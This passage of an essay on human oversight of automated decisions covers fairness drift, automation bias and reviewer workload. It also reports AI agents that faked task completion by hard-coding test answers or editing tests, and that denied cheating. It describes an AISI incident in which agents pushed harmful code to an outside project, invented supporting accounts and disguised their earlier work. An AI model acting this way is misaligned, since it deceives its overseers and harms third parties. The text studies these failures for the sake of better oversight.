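| May | 48 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| July | 44 | 0.73 | 2.2 |
| September | 40 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Each row differs from the one before by four people, which could easily be chance, but comparing September with January shows the trend. The useful baseline is therefore the tool's record when the organisation approved it, and a gap that keeps widening from that point is the sign of drift.

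A new version of the model can have the same effect immediately. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested models with pairs of résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. The size and direction of the bias depended on the model, its training date and the wording of the instructions. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but given this result, an audit of one model is poor evidence about whether a newer version is biased.

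A workflow can be unfair across cases even when it isn't assessing applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* examined the names that models invented for people in various occupations. Women's names were rare among orthopaedic surgeons but in the majority among obstetricians and gynaecologists. In an Indian setting, the models produced surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than others. An employer who fills a training course for recruiters with examples of male surgeons may teach them to expect surgeons to be men, but a reviewer who sees only one slide would find nothing to object to.

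Reviewers therefore need a regular report showing how many people in each group applied, how many the tool recommended and how many went through after human review. The last two figures should be in separate columns, because the reviewers themselves may be widening the gap between groups. The report should give counts as well as ratios, so that nobody mistakes two people out of ten for a trend, and it should show the model version and the figures at approval. Where the groups are large enough, it should also break them down further, for instance by age and sex together.

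The drawback is that the organisation has to record each applicant's group, which is sensitive information. Prégent and Grinbaum mention a similar conflict, in which detailed audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A sensible compromise is to keep the group data out of individual files and give reviewers only the totals. This also discourages a reviewer from trying to repair the ratio by approving the next few women. The manager with 20 files cannot know which women the tool underrated, and favouring whoever comes next would not help those it had already rejected. The manager can read borderline files more carefully and report the pattern to someone who can change the tool.

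### In the rule or the purpose

Some wrongs would remain even if the tool made no errors and treated every group alike. Dutch authorities demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small unexplained cost. To take a hypothetical case, a housing office's software might close any application after two missed appointments, including that of a woman who missed both because she was in hospital. Her record is accurate and the office applies the rule to everyone, but the result is still unfair. The warning sign is a penalty far out of proportion to the fault, where the facts are correct and staff can defend the penalty only by pointing to the rule.

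Reopening her application would not help the next patient who misses an appointment. To recognise that the rule is the problem, the reviewer needs to see the rule and know its purpose. A rule against missed appointments presumably exists to remove people who no longer want housing. The hospital patient still wants housing, so the rule removed someone it was presumably not meant to remove. A reviewer can make that argument without a theory of justice.

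An organisation can also put a sound tool to a use that nobody approved. Suppose a company introduces software to estimate which employees would benefit from training, and staff answer its questions frankly because they want the courses. A year later, a manager who has to cut ten jobs uses the same list to choose them, starting with the lowest scores. The scores may be as accurate as ever, but they are now used for a different decision. A reviewer who sees only the scores cannot detect this change, so the reviewer should also look at who receives the output and what they do with it, and compare that with the written approval.

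Finally, a reviewer needs to consider what happens to people after a process goes wrong. Corrêa and colleagues treat accountability as part of fairness, meaning that those who use a system must justify its decisions and answer for their effects, and the people harmed should be able to obtain a remedy. If a lender's rejection letter gives no reason, no name and no way to reply, an applicant with a wrongly recorded debt cannot find out about the record, let alone correct it. The reviewer can discover this problem by reading the letter as the applicant would and trying to use it to appeal.

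An absence of appeals, which managers may take as good news, could mean that the decisions are sound or that nobody knows how to object. If a lender rejects thousands of people and none complains, the reviewer should at least test whether applicants can find and use the appeals process.

### In an agent's conduct

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, writing files, running programs and sending messages. A reviewer who sees only the finished work can miss a serious problem in how the agent produced it.

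Faked completion is the most common worry in software. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming tasks in which it is easy to cheat. Suppose that a program has to sort any list of numbers, and that the test tries three particular lists. An agent can pass by storing the answers to those three, or by editing the test so that anything passes. The signs are expected answers written straight into the code, and changes to test files that the task did not call for. In *EvilGenie*, a second language model that judged the work was highly effective at catching this in unambiguous cases, while additional tests that the agent had not seen brought only minimal improvement. Checking that the tests pass is therefore a poor substitute for reading what the agent changed.

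Faked completion is a form of reward hacking. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures reward hacking across 25 scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 percent of runs, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

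Because the rates vary so widely, the choice of model greatly affects the reviewer's workload. If an agent met 100 comparable opportunities to cheat in a week, a reviewer could expect just under one incident at the lowest rate, four at 4.1 percent and 63 at the highest. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, also says that small rates add up and that developers should aim for very close to zero. The rates do not transfer directly to an ordinary office, where opportunities to cheat may be rarer or of another kind. Even a low rate can cause difficulty, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for a week may stop looking.

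In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents had deceived people and acted against outsiders during a routine test. AISI had given several models a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an outside software project and invented people to argue for it. When someone objected, the agent altered its earlier work to make it look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

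AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in everyday use. Nine of those ten runs involved one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Deception shows up as a mismatch between an agent's account of its work and the record of its actions. If an agent reports that it has contacted 50 suppliers but the outbox holds 31 messages, the reviewer has found a discrepancy, whatever the explanation. To make this comparison, the reviewer needs a log that the agent cannot edit. The sign of harm to third parties is contact with a person, account or system that the task did not mention. A reviewer who asks only whether the work serves the employer will tend to overlook this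 harm, because the people affected are neither customers nor colleagues and do not appear in the finished product.

The AISI case also shows how an agent can put pressure on a reviewer. A student outside the project had spotted the harmful code and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him, not realising that an AI agent was behind both. He tested the code again and found that he had been right. Two accounts that agree are no more reliable than one if they have the same source, so a reviewer outnumbered in a discussion thread should go back to the evidence.

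### What a model's own assurance is worth

A reviewer who suspects that an agent broke a rule cannot rely on the agent to admit it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it in some runs. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but that would not make their answers more useful to the reviewer.

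Reading the model's written reasoning was not enough either, because it often contained nothing about the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full version of AISI's October account of the July incident, compared models' answers with their conduct more directly. The researchers reconstructed the situation in a simulation, added information that the people affected were real, and then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models frequently carried on in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, since the gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer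 was real. Either way, a good answer to an ethical question did not show that the model would act on it.

The models also gave bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid justifications from the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue. A reviewer who reads such reasoning without checking the facts may find it persuasive. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an automated monitor might also accept it and raise no alarm.

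An agent's assurance that it did not cheat is evidence only to the extent that honest runs produce it more often than dishonest ones. In an invented example, an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs. When asked, it denies cheating in 60 of those 100 runs and in 882 of the 900 honest ones. Of the 942 denials, 60 are false, so a denial lowers the chance of cheating only modestly, from 10 percent to 6.4 percent. Of the 58 admissions, 40 are true, or 69 percent. It can therefore still be worth asking, because an admission justifies an immediate investigation, but a reviewer should not end an investigation because of a denial.

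If a reviewer asks a language model used in hiring whether an applicant's gender affected the score, the model's answer doesn't show what the score would have been under another name. Tan and colleagues found that asking models to explain their hiring decisions may have increased the bias. The reviewer can instead run the résumé again with the name changed and compare the scores.

### When reasonable reviewers disagree

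Two competent reviewers can look at the same output and reach opposite conclusions. With Tallam's chatbot, one reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are correct, and another fails it because the deadline is missing. They agree on the facts but apply different criteria, because nobody has told them which one to use.

The hiring tool that recommended 60 men and 40 women could divide reviewers more deeply. Suppose the whole gap comes from a requirement of five years' unbroken experience, which fewer women meet because more of them have taken time out to care for children. One reviewer points out that applicants with the same record get the same score, which Corrêa and colleagues call individual fairness. Another points out that the tool recommends women at two thirds of the rate for men, which fails group fairness, the standard that groups should receive proportionally similar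 outcomes. Both are right, so reading more files won't settle the disagreement. It may help to ask whether the job really needs five unbroken years. If seven years with a gap would do as well, the employer can drop the requirement and satisfy both reviewers. If the requirement is essential, someone has to decide which kind of fairness takes priority.

Safety and privacy can conflict in the same way. In one of Prégent and Grinbaum's exercises, a panicking chatbot user asks for the conversation to stay private. A reviewer might reasonably want the chatbot to alert someone, or to keep the conversation private so that the user goes on talking. If the chatbot does send an alert, the reviewer must also consider whether it should tell the user. Prégent and Grinbaum ask people to name the values in conflict, look for a measure that serves both, and explain why they accept any remaining trade-off.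 They do not look for a single correct answer.

Tallam recommends finding out why reviewers disagree, because the common practice of taking a vote or averaging their scores discards the most useful information. If one reviewer overlooked a date, the organisation corrects the mistake. If the written criteria left out deadlines, it changes the criteria and rechecks earlier batches. If the citizen's question was too vague to answer, the chatbot should ask for clarification. If the reviewers differ over priorities, such as whether a customer should get an immediate refund or help fixing the product, the organisation has to decide, because a majority of hired reviewers has no authority to set its policy.

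Tallam's opinion piece offers no trial of the method, but the reasoning is sound. A vote can correct one reviewer's mistake if the others have not made it too. If five reviewers all follow the same incomplete criteria, they will all pass the answer that omits the deadline. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a review step works, and a lone objector may be the only person who has noticed the omission. Tallam also cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half did not report how far their human reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements.

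Approving the automated output while the institution is still deciding would settle the matter by default, so reviewers should choose whatever is easiest to undo. They can keep a job applicant in the process for another week, whereas a rejection letter is hard to take back. Once the institution has decided, it should write down the reasons and apply them to the cases it has already closed, including those of the citizens who received the chatbot's answer last month and still don't know about the deadline.

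## Why reviewers miss ethical problems in front of them

A benefits reviewer may have a file open at the sentence about a claimant's hospital stay and still approve the penalty for a missed appointment. The reviewer may not have seen the stay as a reason to doubt the output, or may have thought it too weak a reason to object. Both cases leave the same approval in the record, but encouraging reviewers to speak up would help only those who had noticed something wrong.

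### Detecting a problem and being willing to report it

Langer and colleagues separate these explanations with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for cases with a problem than for cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. Detection ability (d′) is the distance between the two averages. The reporting threshold (c) is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between those averages.

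Let H be the share of problem cases that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28.

Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain an ethical problem. A reviewer who flags 80 percent of the problem cases and 10 percent of the sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. This reviewer catches 8 problems and raises 99 false alarms. If the reviewer starts to demand more evidence before objecting, those rates might fall to 50 percent and 1.7 percent. The reviewer then catches 5 problems and raises about 17 false alarms, but d′ is still 2.12.

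| Invented reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Problems caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 | 99 |
| Wants more evidence | 0.50 | 0.017 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 5 | 17 |
| Accepts less evidence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 9 | 198 |
| Detects better | 0.80 | 0.017 | 2.96 | 0.64 | 8 | 17 |

If the employer sends a memo urging everyone to take more care but doesn't explain what an unfair case looks like, reviewers can respond only by objecting on weaker evidence. They move to the third row, where they catch one more problem and raise 99 more false alarms. If they had been skimming, the memo might also make them read properly for a while, which would raise d′. To reach the last row, they need something that helps them tell fair cases from unfair ones, such as more information on the screen or training in what to look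 for.

False alarms can also lead reviewers to raise their threshold for flagging. If a senior colleague needs 20 minutes to look into each flag, the first reviewer's 107 flags take almost five working days, and 99 of them are false alarms. The colleague will probably ask for fewer flags. If the reviewer agrees and moves to the second row, there are only 22 flags, which take about one day to check. A manager who sees only the number of flags would consider this an improvement, even though the reviewer now misses three more problems.

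It is usually clear which outputs are inaccurate, but Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can tell which are unfair. If a reviewer flags a woman's rejection under the rule requiring five years' unbroken experience, the flag is a hit if the employer has chosen group fairness and a false alarm if it has chosen individual fairness. Nobody can calculate this reviewer's hit rate (H) or false-alarm rate (F) until the employer decides.

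Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured both quantities for gender discrimination. Participants learned a rule that determined, from three performance scores, whether an employee deserved a pay rise. They then saw many employees' names, portraits and scores, along with a panel's decision on each, and flagged the decisions they suspected of bias. The problem cases were the decisions that broke the rule.

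Participants flagged decisions more readily when a pay rise had been refused, which hurts the employee, than when one had been granted. This was mainly because they needed less evidence to flag a refusal, and their ability to tell problem cases from sound ones differed only slightly. Stereotypes about who suffers discrimination and who benefits from it also affected how much evidence they needed. People therefore ask for more evidence when the victim is unexpected or the wrong is an undeserved favour. Because participants had a clear rule to apply, the studies do not show how well people detect that a rule is itself unjust.

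### Automation bias

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

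| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The evidence was in the image every time, but the very experienced readers still missed it in more than half of these cases. The percentages do not carry over to a working clinic, because the researchers invented the AI product and chose its error rate, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute.

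The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people follow wrong advice partly because they overlook signs of an error and partly because they think the system's judgement is better than theirs. It also describes early experience with a system as a strong influence on later behaviour. This fits the mammography study, in which ten good suggestions were enough for people to trust the bad ones that followed. Most automated workflows also start with a run of easy, correct outputs.

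Reviewers are also less likely to challenge a suggestion when doing so creates extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some participants had to correct any error they flagged, which made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many workplaces create the same incentive by requiring a written reason for every override but not for approvals. The reason helps whoever investigates the case later, but the reviewer can avoid writing it by agreeing with the software.

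Participants who were sceptical of AI detected more errors in that experiment and were more accurate overall. Employers should hesitate to recruit sceptics on this basis, because the task had clear right answers and sceptics could check which suggestions were wrong. The European professionals also distrusted AI advice, but they did not distrust the discriminatory tool in particular.

Experts who form their own view first may be harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether more or less than 25 percent of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, and then saw the AI's estimate. They switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. This rate is not comparable with the mammography figures, because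 the 560 assessments include all those where the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

An AI recommendation can also change which kinds of errors a person makes without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some used a tool that helped them explore the evidence but recommended nothing. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups, as was d′, a measure of how well people distinguish the two cases. However, people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before confirming a theme. Those who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but they also needed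 less evidence when they received a recommendation.

In fraud detection, the same shift would lead reviewers to confirm more accusations on weaker evidence, including false ones, without changing the overall error rate. An employer who tracks only accuracy would have no reason to investigate. The exploration tool avoided the shift, but decisions took 48.5 seconds with it, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation. Word puzzles are very different from fraud files, and each person made only 20 decisions, so the finding needs to be repeated with working reviewers.

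Warning reviewers about automation bias may not achieve much, because it doesn't change the screen they work from or the deadlines they face. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that its causes are technical, psychological, social and normative, and that many of them lie in the workplace, outside the provider's control.

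### Written reasons that discourage checking

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) suggests that when software gives written reasons for its recommendations, reviewers can become less likely to judge the reasoning for themselves. Employers often ask for such explanations so that reviewers will judge it. The paper reports a field experiment led from Harvard Business School and run with MIT Solve, a programme that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition and decided which should go on to the next round.

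Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, where evaluators can check the facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded alike.

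That result is a problem for ethical review because the questions employers most want a human to answer can't be settled by looking up a fact. GPT-4 produced both its recommendation and its rationale by predicting plausible text, so the rationale was not a record of how it reached the recommendation. A reviewer who reads a fluent paragraph on why an applicant would not fit the team can agree with it but has no facts to check.

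The team has published more than one account of whether the decisions improved. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, with no further gain from the rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, which reports that only the bare recommendations improved decisions. According to that version, the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, because people accepted the text instead of checking for themselves. In both accounts, the rationales increased compliance and did not improve decisions.

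*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports an experiment in which explanations written by a language model somewhat increased reliance on its predictions without substantially changing accuracy, however persuasive the explanations were.

The Harvard study tracked mouse movements and found that evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when they had a rationale to examine. Looking closely may have made them disagree, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support. Either way, a rationale seems more useful when it contains claims that the reviewer can check against the file.

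### Rare problems and falling attention

People are worse at finding things that seldom turn up. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that people missed more mainly because, after a long run of pictures without a tool, they wanted stronger evidence before saying they had found one.

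Problems are just as rare in the invented queue above, with 10 in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who has approved 99 problem-free cases in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be problem-free too, and will usually be right.

AI agents that write code produce such a queue at high speed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This does not by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, users reject 39 percent of plans. They evidently do have opinions about the agent's work, and they express them more often when reviewing a plan than when reviewing a single command.

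To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

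Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing permission requests with that automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Real users may do better because they have more to lose, or worse because many have chosen to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether. Dangerous commands are also easier to spot than most ethical problems, so a reviewer who approves deleting a database after fifty earlier requests is unlikely to stop at a subtly unfair shortlist.

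Paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as the software improves, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that checking a case properly takes the reviewer effort worth £1, and that the employer pays a bonus for each real problem found. If one case in 20 has a problem, a bonus of £20 makes checking worthwhile. If one in 1,000 does, the bonus has to be £1,000, which will tempt reviewers to report anything that might qualify. Employers can pay for the checking itself instead, but then they need a way to verify that it happened, such as adding cases with known problems to the queue.

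### Ethical fading

A reviewer who is paying attention can also miss an ethical problem because they are considering a different question. In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick describe how people lose sight of the moral side of a decision when they come to see it as a business, legal or technical matter. They can then do, with a clear conscience, something they would refuse to do if they recognised it as wrong. Tenbrunsel and Messick attribute this to self-deception and name euphemistic language as one thing that makes it easy.

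In their earlier paper, *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), participants played managers of firms that had agreed to run costly equipment to clean their emissions. Some faced a small fine if an unlikely inspection found that they had broken the agreement. They kept to the agreement less than participants who faced no fine, and were more likely to describe the choice as a business decision. The fine let them work out whether breaking the agreement was worth the money.

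This was a role-play with no real emissions, so it shows that a frame can shift but gives little evidence of how often that happens at work. Still, review screens contain many things that could prompt such a shift. A housing office might describe a family's eviction as "case closure", show a target for closures per day, and offer the buttons "valid" and "invalid". A reviewer who asks whether the closure is valid under the rules is using the screen as designed.

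Suppose a reviewer checks only for factual errors and flags 5 percent of files, whether or not they contain an ethical problem. In signal detection terms, the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) for ethical problems are both 0.05, so d′ is zero. If each batch of 1,000 cases contains 10 ethical problems, this reviewer will catch an average of one every two batches, by luck. If the employer demands ten times as many objections, the reviewer will catch about 5 problems per batch and raise about 495 false alarms, no better than flagging files by coin toss. The same reviewer may have an excellent d′ for factual errors, so a test of factual accuracy would falsely reassure the employer.

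The experiment with the emissions fine also suggests some caution about adding an ethics tick-box backed by a small penalty. Reviewers may come to treat fairness as a form to complete, especially if nobody reads it.

### Gradual change

Reviewers judge a case partly by comparing it with recent ones, and this fails when those cases have been getting worse. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), asked participants to approve or reject another person's estimates of how much money was in jars of pennies. Some participants saw the estimates become inflated in small steps, while others saw honest estimates followed by a sudden jump. The final estimates were equally inflated, but participants were more likely to approve them if the increase had been gradual.

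Gino and Bazerman attribute the effect at least partly to a failure to notice. A more charitable explanation is that people who can't count the pennies may sensibly use earlier estimates to judge what a normal jar holds. The danger for a reviewer is the same either way, because each output they approve makes the next, slightly worse one look normal.

Employers should not rely heavily on the pennies study until other researchers have repeated it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four of her other papers, which she denies.

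The mechanism is plausible without it. The invented hiring tool drifted this way, recommending slightly fewer women every two months, and standards of review can too. A team that reads whole files in January, but skips the attachments by March and the comments by June, may sincerely believe it is doing what it always did. A fixed point of comparison, such as a few old cases with the team's original decisions, would show the change.

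### Someone else's responsibility

In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968), participants sat alone in a room and heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the recording ended, 85 percent of those who believed nobody else could hear went for help, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. Darley and Latané attributed the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

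The participants had noticed the emergency, so this cause mostly raises the threshold for acting. In a review queue it may also weaken detection, because a reviewer who expects a colleague to read the file has less reason to read it. For example, if two reviewers each independently catch 60 percent of problems, together they catch 84 percent. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 30 percent, together they catch 51 percent, which is less than one attentive reviewer would catch alone.

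A manager who knows that the hiring software has passed a bias audit could reasonably assume that someone has dealt with fairness, and concentrate on whether the candidate can do the job. The auditor may have approved the software expecting a manager to review each decision. Automation bias appears to vary with how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so it probably helps to state in writing who is responsible for which kind of problem.

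### Too many cases

All of these causes get worse when reviewers have less time. In a 7.5-hour working day without breaks, a reviewer with 50 cases has nine minutes for each, which may be enough to trace the two or three claims on which a decision depends back to the file. With 500 cases, the reviewer has 54 seconds for each, which is only enough time to read a summary and click a button.

Reviewers who want to read some cases properly must neglect others. A reviewer with 500 cases could give 450 of them ten seconds each and have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 50. This works only if the reviewer picks the right 50. Ten seconds leaves little time to consider anything except the software's own score, so an error in the score also affects which cases are never read properly.

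Reviewers' workloads can rise quickly when AI increases output. In software development, colleagues normally read and comment on proposed changes to a program, called pull requests, before the changes take effect. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The developers had reached that goal by April 2026. There were then 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

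| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The data used by He and colleagues don't show how carefully anyone read the code, and a reviewer may approve without comment after reading thoroughly. But if reviewers had started reading twice as much code, they would probably have found more to comment on.

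The trend extends beyond one company with unlimited AI tools, which is a special case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines publicly available AI projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of the early-2024 rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. Since comments fell almost as much on changes with no sign of AI use, the most likely explanation is that reviewers had less attention for everything, although the second group surely includes some undetected AI-written code.

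The company that He and colleagues studied saw no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It does not show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because developers reverse a change mostly when it breaks something. A change that makes a program rank applicants unfairly can run for years without causing a fault, so the reversal rate does not show whether reviewers would still catch it.

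## Which competences reviewers need and whether training supplies them

More time helps only a reviewer who knows what to look for. In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses a language model to draft its decisions. A woman with multiple sclerosis applies for help with the costs of her disability, and the model drafts a refusal on the grounds that she can walk 200 metres and missed her assessment appointment. The reviewer sees the draft next to a button marked "approve" and can open the applicant's 30-page file. The refusal has several faults, and a reviewer needs different kinds of knowledge to spot them.

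### Four kinds of competence

Multiple sclerosis varies from day to day, and this office's rules require it to assess how far an applicant can walk on most days. A reviewer who knows the subject will therefore ask how often the applicant can walk 200 metres, while one who doesn't will find the figure in the file and conclude that the draft is right. Shawn Spooner, chief technology officer of the advertising company Billups, gives a commercial example in IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*: when software puts a Nike billboard in a setting unrelated to sport, his staff recognise a mistake that the AI does not detect.

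The figure came from a physiotherapist, who wrote that the woman managed 200 metres "on a good day". The model left out the last four words. Suppose it often drops such qualifications when it condenses scanned notes, but rarely gets dates wrong. A reviewer who does not know how this system fails may carefully check the dates and never look at the physiotherapist's note.

Subject experts do not automatically know where an AI tool is likely to go wrong. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most started marking the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. Some groups then proposed concentrating on a few tests, such as those with no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worse on them. They were guessing, and a list of the grader's past mistakes would have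 helped them more. Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told IT Brew that reviewers need to understand where a tool is likely to go wrong and need some way to inspect how it produced a result.

The woman missed her appointment because the office held it on the second floor of a building without a lift. The draft is accurate on this point, and the rules allow the office to refuse anyone who does not attend. A reviewer who lacks ethical sensitivity will see only a missed appointment. One who notices the problem still has to work out what the office owes her, perhaps a new appointment or a decision from her medical records alone. Employers say they want people like this, and in a survey by the engineers' association IEEE, 44 percent of technology leaders ranked "ethical practices" as a top skill for candidates in AI jobs.

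The letter also doesn't tell her that she can appeal, or by when. A reviewer who doesn't know the rights of the people affected won't notice the omission, and the recipient may lose her chance to appeal. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because the office can add a standard paragraph to every letter, though a template won't help a reviewer notice that a building has no lift.

### A course in four steps

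Prégent and Grinbaum, who work at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, designed their course mainly for the ethical part of this work. Participants go through four steps:

1. They identify ethical issues with the help of a checklist and select the most serious. The questions fall under seven requirements from a European Commission assessment list of 2020: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability.
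2. They map each issue to the requirement it affects, which makes them spell out why it matters. Concerns about automated reports in healthcare, for example, could belong under oversight or under robustness.
3. They choose up to eight measures from a portfolio of 119, or write their own.
4. They look for tensions between the requirements and justify the trade-offs they accept.

One version is for people who design AI systems and another is for people who review them. The reviewers' checklist begins with extra questions about the system's role, who will operate it and whom it affects. A session lasts three hours. It consists of a half-hour introduction, 90 minutes of work in groups of up to seven, a short break, and a discussion of 45 to 60 minutes in which the groups question one another's choices. Beginners get an hour of theory and skip the measures.

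In one mock review, participants assess a fictional plan for software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays. The software drafts the report when its confidence that an image is normal exceeds 0.95, and the radiologist can accept the draft with one click. The hospitals expect to handle up to 40 percent of reports this way. For these images, the radiologist sees the draft and the confidence score, but no highlighted regions. After the radiologist signs, the software compares the signed report with its own interpretation and flags large differences for a second review. Some hospitals want fewer of these second reviews because they slow work down. Some patients may see an AI-generated report before a doctor has talked to them.

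A less obvious problem is that the second review cannot detect careless approval. If the radiologist accepts the draft unchanged, the signed report matches the software's interpretation, whatever the image shows.

The trainers' guide to another of the mock reviews allots all 90 minutes to other steps: five to silent reading, 30 to the issues, 10 to mapping and 45 to measures. Groups turn to tensions, which need at least another 15 minutes, only if time remains, although the pilot sessions had shown that people find this step difficult.

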